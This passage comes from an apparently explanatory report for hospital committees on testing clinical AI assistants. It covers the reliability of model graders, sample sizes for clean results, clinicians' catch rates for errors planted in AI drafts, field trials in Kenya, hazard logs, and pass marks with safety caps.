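Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 findings. They matched the existing grades on 25 and were never off by more than one grade. Jiang and colleagues report a similar pattern in medical education, where an early clinical reasoning rubric had a reliability of 0.53 to 0.64 and its revision had 0.84, though in separate studies. A hospital should therefore define a severe error in writing before anyone grades a draft.

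*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far raw agreement overstates reliability. It compared the verdicts of 21 model graders with the correct or human-chosen answers on three benchmarks of general tasks. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa on MT-Bench, where people compare chatbot answers, and on average 24 and 10 points higher on the other two.

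On MT-Bench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa exaggerates the effect of chance because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties. With three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but Norman and colleagues report about 0.48. Correcting for chance still matters, as the smaller gaps on the other benchmarks show.

Their other results may be more useful to a hospital. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated a test, but it favoured the answer in one of the two positions, choosing it about 69% of the time instead of 50%. If a vendor reports only that its grader is consistent, the grader could still be biased. The graders' rankings also changed between benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on another. All 21 graders showed very little preference for longer answers, a known weakness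 of older graders.

A grader's measured agreement with experts also depends on which expert judgment it is compared with. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51%. Correlation is even weaker evidence than agreement, as Jiang and colleagues point out. A grader that always scores two points below the clinicians correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score.

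Kappa can be low even when graders usually agree, if nearly all the verdicts are the same (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). This matters when severe failures are rare. For example, a grader that catches 80% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 1.2% of good ones has a kappa of 0.79 if half the drafts are bad. The same grader has a kappa of 0.53 if one in 100 is bad. The committee should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates alongside kappa.

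### Strict and lenient marking

A grader's instructions can change a failure rate more than the choice of product does. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and the team kept the 5,898 that seemed important. Two models from different companies then tried to reject each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 that survived affected 31.3% of the notes.

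Many of the errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two of the products invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. If a hospital also uses an AI scribe, its ward assistant may later treat an invented examination in the record as fact.

The team then rechecked a fifth of the notes with the same model and evidence but a more lenient standard of proof. The model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict standard and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%.

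Neither standard is clearly better. The physician author upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample, so the strict count contains few false alarms. But the physician author also judged nine out of nine rejected errors that looked important to be genuine, so the strict count probably misses real problems.

A committee can't compare one vendor's 5% error rate with another's 20% unless the same grader applied the same instructions to both. Differences in graders or instructions may also explain some of the disagreement between published studies. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits of scribes but 23.1% in this audit. When the team counted affected notes the same way as one of the earlier audits, the figures were close, at 15.4% and 18%.

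### Juries of models

Some researchers use several models as a jury, hoping that their errors cancel out, but a jury may not do better than the best single model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined chatbot replies to people with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single model.

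*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), which is unrelated to NOHARM, used a larger jury of five models. They scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, and an answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind reached 0.4. By this rule, 13.4% of the answers to MedQA exam questions were critical.

No physician checked the verdicts, so that figure doesn't estimate how many answers were dangerous. The strictest model's average score was more than twice that of the most lenient model, which had written all the answers. The instructions described scores up to 0.5 as acceptable, although 0.4 was enough for a critical verdict. They also left out a prepared question about omissions. Using the median limits the influence of one unusual model, but it can't correct for an error that most of the models miss.

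### How many clean cases are enough?

Even with a perfect answer key and grader, a small test can miss a serious problem. If an assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the ward assistant produces 300 drafts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. One failure would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

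The upper limit on the failure rate for a sub-task depends only on the cases that test it. If 15 of the 300 patients take a blood thinner that interacts with the proposed antibiotic, and the assistant handles all 15 correctly, the exact upper limit for that sub-task is still 18%. At that failure rate, the committee would have a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the 15 cases.

To bring that limit down to 1%, the committee would need about 300 such patients. Since they make up 15 in every 300 records, finding that many by random selection would take 6,000 records. The committee could review far fewer by asking the pharmacy for a list of patients who took warfarin with an antibiotic and sampling from that. It should report the result separately, because these patients don't represent the ward as a whole.

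A clean result is even weaker evidence when the grader misses omissions. If clinicians read only the drafts that the grader flags and find no real omissions, the upper limit on the omission rate rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of drafts tested and d is the share of omissions the grader detects. The one-request method detects 36.9%, so a clean result on 300 drafts allows an omission rate of up to 2.7% instead of 1%. For the 15 warfarin patients, the limit rises from 18% to about 49%. Clinicians should read all 15 of those drafts, and in larger tests they should also read a random sample of the drafts that the grader passed.

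### Several drafts from one patient

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. A hospital might collect 300 drafts by following 60 patients for five days each, but those drafts would not be independent. If the assistant overlooks a patient's warfarin on Monday because it is mentioned in a scanned letter, it will probably overlook it on Tuesday too. NOHARM's altered versions of one case were not independent either.

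The same correction applies:

effective number = total drafts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of drafts per patient, and ρ is the intraclass correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 drafts count as only 300 ÷ 3 = 100 independent cases, and the upper limit after a test with no failures is 3% instead of 1%. If all five results for each patient are the same, the drafts count as only 60 cases and the limit is 5%.

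Repeated runs of the same case cause a similar problem. When Fox and colleagues counted three runs on each note as separate results, two of their eight graders seemed to detect omissions. The gaps between detection and false alarms were 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors, where about 2 is the usual threshold for treating a difference as real. When they reduced the runs to one verdict per note, the gaps shrank to 1.2 and 1.7, too small to be convincing evidence that either grader detected omissions.

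The simplest solution is to include one randomly chosen draft per patient in the main count and keep the others for studying how advice changes from day to day. A hospital that wants to use every draft can ask a statistician to resample whole patients, as the NOHARM team did with whole cases. Patients from one ward can also share a problem, for example when a clinic sends all its letters as images, so the committee should draw records from every ward that will use the assistant.

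## What happens when clinicians use the assistant?

A test on past records measures drafts that no doctor has acted on, whereas on the ward a doctor reads each draft before signing it. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to check every output and take responsibility for it. The value of this safeguard depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the assistant's errors that the clinician notices and corrects. Hospitals seldom measure this rate.

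Doctors can report only the errors they notice, so surveying them can't show how many they miss. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, and 41% said they corrected nearly every note.

A doctor can also make a good draft worse by deleting sound advice. Deployment reviewers therefore have to test the doctor and the assistant together.

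### The NOHARM physician trial

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial on NOHARM's 100 original cases with 101 US physicians. All were generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine, and about half worked at academic medical centres. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, meaning internet search and medical reference works but no AI tools
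- a chat window connected to GPT-5.4
- any resource the physician chose, including chatbots and clinical AI products

The order of the conditions varied between physicians. The trial produced 606 plans, 202 per condition. The team scored them with the same rubrics and model grader it used for the AI systems' answers.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, though the gains were modest. Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, and they averaged just 1.8 messages on the cases where they used it. Plans written with AI outscored the rest by a wider margin, but that comparison isn't randomised, and the physicians who chose to use AI may have been more skilled or used it on easier cases.

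Even with help, the physicians scored below many of the models working alone. One reason, visible in the chat logs, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out of the plan.

The team calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice, so the physicians must have included useful actions that GPT-5.4 didn't suggest. For the woman with pneumonia, for example, the doctor might remember to repeat the kidney tests and the assistant might suggest the clotting tests. A plan can include both, but when the doctor's diagnosis differs from the assistant's, the doctor has to choose one.

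This calculation doesn't show that doctors should accept every suggestion. F1 includes a penalty for wrong suggestions, so the additions did more good than harm on average, but one dangerous suggestion could still injure a patient. The combined plans would also be longer. NOHARM's strict marking of implied actions and counselling may explain part of the physicians' shortfall, and results from its outpatient cases may not apply well to work on a ward.

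Earlier trials had similar results, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the two later trials.

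### Planted errors in drafted messages

The NOHARM trial shows that physicians drop good suggestions, but it doesn't measure how often they catch bad ones. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured this using AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages, four of which had drafts containing errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were gone.

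On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

As Fox and colleagues point out, the physicians missed omissions about as often as wrong statements, although omissions should be harder to notice. Four flawed drafts are too few to rule out a real difference. Still, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will catch errors that are visible in the draft.

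The catch rate on a ward could be higher or lower than in the simulation. Doctors may take more care when a real patient is involved, but they also have less time. The simulation also had errors in 22% of the drafts, and doctors who see a serious error only once in 50 drafts may stop looking for them.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according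 to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. If the second group also got 90.5% right when the advice was sound, they got only about 62% right when it was flawed, since (90.5 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 76.1.

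The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the difference between good and bad advice but can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues that comes closer to answering that question. In that trial, systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent the drop.

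Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw the answer and sources from CORA, a retrieval-based assistant, judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

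Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The results were more worrying for the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong.

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Decisions | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported the wrong answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one source supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

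These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise citation quality, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it. Even so, a citation that looks relevant is a poor reason for a doctor to stop checking. By these counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the assisted physicians again did worse than the assistant alone.

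Wrong advice doesn't always mislead experts. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an image model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, which probably made it easier to reject a bad suggestion. A ward doctor who hasn't read the letter that mentions warfarin can't check the draft's drug list in the same way.

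Showing physicians accuracy information alongside an assistant's recommendations may improve their diagnostic reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other models rated the accuracy of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

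The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A traffic light also depends on the other models' ability to find the error, and model graders are weak at finding omissions. If a draft leaves out the clotting tests, a green light could falsely reassure the doctor.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

The largest field studies come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's work during the visit. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

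Across 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of clinicians who had the tool. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18. Safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid some errors without prompting.

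However, the physicians judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more complete ones, so some of the improvement may be more in the notes than in the care. Patients' own reports differed little between the groups. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of both Penda and OpenAI were among the authors.

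A later randomised trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate instead favoured the tool, with an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77. However, the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

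Expert reviewers again gave higher ratings to the records of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. Better plans may have had little effect on recovery because treatment seldom failed in either group. The trial's estimates of the tool's effect range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that it was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

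Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 439 of these involved sound advice that the clinician did not fully follow, since the clinician fully followed the advice in at most 195 of them and at most 82 involved alerts with lower ratings. Not fully following good advice was a bigger problem here than accepting bad advice, as it was in the NOHARM trial.

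Penda had already seen this problem with its first version, which clinicians had to open themselves. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Penda also tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and were uncomfortable changing it. The later version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it.

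In Nairobi, AI Consult checks a plan the clinician has already made, so if the model overlooks something, the clinician's plan still stands. The ward assistant drafts the plan for a doctor to check, so anything it omits can also be missing from the final plan. Penda's results are therefore better evidence for a tool that comments on doctors' plans than for one that drafts them.

### Members of the public

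Good advice is also of little use if the user can't get it from the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as whether to seek urgent care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice.

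Bean and colleagues report that the models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified the conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

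The models are old, but gaps in their medical knowledge were not the main obstacle, since they identified nearly all the conditions on their own. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. Doctors are better able to choose relevant facts and judge an answer, which may explain why AI helped them in several other trials. The ward assistant avoids part of the problem by reading the record itself, but a doctor who types a summary into a general chatbot can still leave out an important drug such as warfarin.

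### How many errors reach patients

If e is the share of drafts with a serious error and c is the catch rate, the share of signed plans that still contain the error is

residual error rate = e × (1 − c)

Suppose 6% of the ward assistant's drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch a third of these errors, roughly the rate in the study by Biro and colleagues. Then 0.06 × 2/3 = 4% of the signed plans still contain a serious error. At 20 drafts a day, the assistant writes 7,300 a year, of which 438 contain a serious error. Doctors correct 146 of those and sign the other 292 with the error still in them. A pharmacist or nurse may catch some of the remaining errors, and not all the rest will cause injury.

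To bring the residual error rate down to 1% through review alone, doctors would have to catch five out of six errors. If they caught errors at the original rate, an assistant with a 1.5% error rate would also leave a residual rate of 1%.

A better assistant may also make doctors less watchful. If its error rate halves, fewer errors get through review unless the share that doctors miss more than doubles. That share can't double for doctors who already miss two-thirds of errors, but it can for careful reviewers. If they miss 20% of errors when 6% of drafts are flawed, 1.2% of drafts are still flawed after review. If they miss 50% when only 3% are flawed, that figure rises to 1.5%.

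The formula leaves out errors that doctors introduce into sound drafts. Suppose they delete something vital from 2% of the 94% of drafts that have no serious error. That adds about 1.9 percentage points, so 5.9% of plans would have a serious error after review, barely below the 6% before it. Whether 5.9% is acceptable depends on how doctors perform without the assistant. If 10% of the plans they write without it contain an error this serious, the assistant is still an improvement.

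### Does clinician review make an assistant safe?

Supporters of clinician review can argue that a doctor knows things the record lacks and is accountable for the decision. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote a study of drafted messages, doesn't expect software to answer patients without a clinician first editing the reply. The field evidence offers some support, since clinicians in Nairobi kept control of every decision and neither study found harm caused by the tool.

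Wu and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that mental load and time pressure undermine the safeguard, and that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks like a complete one. They also think doctors won't be able to check every case as the volume of AI advice grows, and suggest using other models as reviewers. In their tests, a second model improved the advice only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Review by another company's model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 points. But two models can overlook the same thing, and a hospital would still need a person with the authority to stop the tool.

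Much of the disagreement depends on what the reviewer can compare the advice with. The pathologists had the tissue in front of them and were seldom misled. The dermatologists had committed to an answer first, and kept it in 65% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The physicians reviewing messages started from the draft and missed two-thirds of the errors. These studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, and Everett and colleagues found that AI helped whether it answered before or after the clinician. But the pattern suggests that the ward doctor will be better at catching a mistake about how the patient looks this morning than one about what an old letter says.

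Looking up every source would solve this but could take as long as writing the plan. Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, warns against leaving doctors "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". The evidence supports treating review as a partial safeguard, not as proof that a signed draft is safe, and the hospital has to measure how well it works.

### A planted-error exercise

A hospital can use past records to measure how often its own clinicians catch the assistant's errors, without putting current patients at risk. Clinicians first correct a set of the assistant's drafts, then plant one serious error in some of them. For patients like the woman with pneumonia, they could remove the clotting tests, list a drug she stopped last year as current, or change the interval between antibiotic doses.

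Suppose 30 ward doctors each review 20 drafts in the time they would have on a normal morning. Three of each doctor's drafts contain a planted error, one for each of three error types. If the doctors catch 30 of the 90 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 24% to 44%. If they catch 10 of the 30 errors of a single type, the range for that type is about 19% to 51%. The hospital should use several examples of each type, because one unusually obvious error could distort the result.

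Doctors should know that the exercise may include errors, but not how many or where. This will probably make them more alert than usual, so the result is more likely to overstate the catch rate on the ward than to understate it. To measure how doctors perform without the assistant, the hospital can have them write plans for other patients from the records alone, rotating the cases so that some doctors handle each case with the assistant and others handle it without.

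Reviewers should also time each review and count the sound recommendations that doctors delete. If doctors correct the wrong doses but overlook the missing clotting tests, the hospital could have a pharmacist check every patient on warfarin, or have ordinary software add a clotting-test prompt whenever a plan combines warfarin with an interacting antibiotic. One of these changes would probably be a better remedy than additional general training. The hospital can then repeat the exercise with new cases to see whether the change worked.

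## How should a committee turn test results into a decision?

The committee may have a dozen results, some favorable and some not. The ward assistant might list drugs well but miss some clotting tests, and doctors might catch only a few of those omissions. If the committee chooses its standards after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick ones the product meets. It should therefore define the permitted uses, list the hazards and set the pass marks before any testing. It should then test the assistant on local records and in a silent run, and approve, restrict, defer or refuse it.

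### Intended and prohibited uses

The statement of intended use should come with a list of prohibited uses. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes that a hospital's oversight body approve both, along with the eligible patients and the data the tool depends on. The framework is for AI that interprets heart tests, but these points apply equally to language models. For the ward assistant, prohibited uses might include chemotherapy dosing, resuscitation decisions and any plan for a pregnant patient.

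Users may not keep to the list. Duke University Health System's Scout answers questions about a patient's record and cites its sources, but is not meant to diagnose or recommend treatment. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 80,465 requests to Scout. In 14.7% of them, the user wanted Scout to evaluate or derive something, a category that includes harmless calculations but also risk assessments and recommendations. So for each prohibited use, the committee should ask whether software can block it, for example by disabling the assistant on maternity wards.

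### The hazard log and the safety case

A hazard log lists the ways a system could harm patients and records the cause, severity, likelihood, control and owner of each hazard. A clinical safety case is an argument, based on the log and the test results, that the remaining risks are acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two standards for this work. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them. The hospital can start with the vendor's hazard log but has to add its own hazards, such as laboratory results that arrive after the assistant has run.

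The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* rates likelihood and consequence on five-level scales and combines them into a risk score from 1 to 5. With that matrix, the ward assistant's row for a missing kidney result might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft sets the interval between levofloxacin doses without a current creatinine result |
| Cause | The result is missing or late, and the model assumes a normal value |
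| Possible harm | The drug builds up and causes seizures or disturbs the heart's rhythm |
| Severity | Major |
| Likelihood and risk before controls | Medium; risk 3 |
| Controls | Software inserts "creatinine: not found"; the draft leaves later doses open; the prescribing system holds the second dose until a result arrives |
| Likelihood and risk after controls | Very low; risk 2 |
| Owner | Lead pharmacist for general medicine |

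The "not found" entry might only reduce the likelihood from medium to low, because the model can ignore it, and at this severity that leaves the score at 3. The hold on the second dose works whatever the model writes, so it is the main reason for rating the remaining likelihood as very low.

The matrix defines medium likelihood only as "possible", but test results can give the committee a number to discuss. Suppose 2% of the assistant's 7,300 drafts a year lack a creatinine result, and the assistant fails to flag 10% of those gaps. About 15 drafts a year would then have an unflagged gap. If doctors catch a third of them, they would sign about ten, or fewer if some of the patients don't need a drug whose dose depends on kidney function.

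The current versions of the standards date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory but named AI governance as a critical gap. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. For now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to impose a stricter duty to comply and extend it to IT suppliers.

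A hazard log covers only the failures that someone thought of. The silent run and the tests on local records will probably reveal others to add.

### Pass marks

Duke has published some of its pass marks. Clinicians can save a Scout prompt for reuse, and the more people who will use it, the more evidence Duke requires. A prompt for up to about five users must first succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients. For about six to 20 users, the local team must evaluate at least 30 runs and include safety in the evaluation. Wider use requires central approval and continuing automated checks.

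It is sensible to require more evidence as a prompt spreads, but five patients are very few. If each patient's result is scored as pass or fail, a prompt must pass on all five to exceed 85%. A prompt that is accurate only 70% of the time would still pass the accuracy test 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had independently validated these thresholds. By August 2026, only two of the 752 saved prompts had completed approval for the whole health system. A prompt that only one person uses needs no test, because that person is expected to check every output.

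The hazard log is a better starting point for a pass mark than a round number such as 85%. For the ward assistant, the committee could allow a higher failure rate for advice about walking than for advice about clotting tests, and check the clotting advice on more patients.

### Weighted totals, minimums and safety caps

The committee also needs a rule for combining the results. If it compares a weighted total with a single pass mark, a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another.

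Ontario gave accuracy too little weight when it bought AI scribes. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, the accuracy of the medical notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. With those weights, a product with no marks for accuracy could still score 96%, while a perfect product from a vendor with no presence in the province might score only 70%.

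The province approved 20 vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that evaluators had noticed errors in the notes from most of the approved systems. Five of the vendors had not submitted the required threat and privacy assessments. Tech Newsday notes that there were no reports of harm to patients. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objected that the systems tested were several years old and that newer ones were better, which may be true but doesn't justify the weights.

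Sub-task minimums prevent some of these trade-offs by requiring a pass in every area. A safety cap applies to a single critical criterion. Jiang and colleagues recommend such caps, but their proposed design still needs validation.

In the example below, the ward assistant needs a weighted total of 90%, a minimum score on each sub-task, and no more than one critical failure of any kind. The critical failure for monitoring is leaving out clotting tests when a patient on warfarin starts an interacting antibiotic.

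| Sub-task | Weight | Checks passed | Minimum | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List current drugs and allergies | 20% | 97% | 90% | 0 |
| Carry over existing diagnoses | 10% | 98% | 90% | 0 |
| Explain a new symptom | 15% | 88% | 80% | 0 |
| Score severity and set doses | 15% | 94% | 90% | 0 |
| Choose treatment | 20% | 96% | 90% | 0 |
| Plan monitoring and follow-up | 10% | 91% | 85% | 12 |
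| Revise yesterday's plan | 10% | 90% | 85% | 0 |
| Verdict | | Total 93.8%: pass | All met: pass | Fail |

The monitoring score comes from 300 checks, 60 of which concern clotting tests for patients like the woman with pneumonia. The assistant missed 12 of those 60, or one in five. Fixing all 12 would raise the weighted total by only 0.4 points, to 94.2%.

The committee would have caught the problem with its minimums if it had treated clotting tests as a separate sub-task. A cap is in effect a minimum for one criterion, so it works only if someone has recognised that criterion as critical.

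*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics that shows why even a very high average needs this kind of check. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters included an actively harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

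### The cost of strict caps

A strict cap can reject a good assistant by chance. Suppose the committee would accept an assistant that misses 1% of clotting tests, but not one that misses 5%. The table shows how often each of three caps would lead to the wrong decision.

| Cap | Rejects the 1% assistant | Passes the 5% assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 60 patients | 45% | 5% |
| Up to one failure in 60 patients | 12% | 19% |
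| Up to three failures in 150 patients | 6% | 5% |

With 60 patients, a committee that relaxes the cap rejects fewer good assistants but approves more bad ones. Only a larger sample reduces both errors. Adding more caps makes it more likely that a good assistant is rejected by chance. If five criteria each allow no failures in 60 patients, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% on each, independently, would pass all five only about 5% of the time. The committee should therefore reserve caps for a few criteria that it can test properly.

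Clinicians should also confirm each critical failure before it counts. Stanford University (2026) reports that in a pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts hospital summaries, a physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm. The summary omitted that the patient had completed a course of antibiotics and was taking oral antibiotics for an unrelated reason. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk. If a committee's cap had allowed no such failures, that one rating could have determined its decision.

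Each cap on omissions also needs a matching limit on needless warnings or tests.

### Comparison with present care

Rejecting an imperfect assistant doesn't guarantee better care. On a weekend, the alternative may be a plan that a junior doctor writes without a pharmacist's help, or a two-day wait for a specialist. NOHARM included a comparison with doing nothing and showed that this also carries a risk of serious harm.

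The committee can measure current care by using the same rubric to mark plans that doctors write without the assistant. Suppose doctors working alone miss the clotting tests for 18 of the 60 patients. The assistant misses them for 12, and the doctors reviewing its drafts catch a third of those, leaving eight. If the committee refused the assistant because of the cap, it would be rejecting a tool that more than halves the number of missed tests.

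However, this comparison can make a weak product look acceptable. The worse a hospital's current care is, the easier it is to improve on, so understaffed hospitals could end up with the poorest tools. The assistant's errors may also affect different patients from those harmed by current care, including some whose doctor would have remembered the clotting tests without a draft to rely on. The hospital also has other options, such as a clotting-test prompt in its prescribing software.

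An assistant that fails a cap should not get unrestricted approval, however poor present care is. The committee can then use the comparison to choose between restricted use, deferral and refusal, as long as the comparison includes the best alternative the hospital could realistically provide.

### What hospitals found in their own tests

Published reviews show that local testing finds problems that are hard to predict from a benchmark. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record and also runs fixed tasks. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe two early pilots of these fixed tasks. Two-thirds of the draft patient histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses. The team learned that it needed to tailor data retrieval to each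 task and have clinical experts refine the prompts.

Before extending ChatEHR's chat tool to the whole organisation, the team checked 447 summaries from the pilot. They averaged 2.49 claims each that the record did not support. Typical errors were about the order of events, numerical results or who had done what. The team presented its findings to the hospital's executives, who approved the rollout in September 2025. Users had to watch a training video that stressed checking the output. After launch, summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, so the pilot had predicted real use well. But the method checks only what a summary contains, so it can't count omissions.

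At Duke, a randomised trial in seven specialties found that Scout cut the time for a task by 37.6%, and its accuracy, completeness and relevance met the trial's standards. Reviewers checked 187 of its statements and found no fabricated content. Later testing still found two important defects:

- In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary prompt found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses, and by June it had applied the rule to all Scout users.
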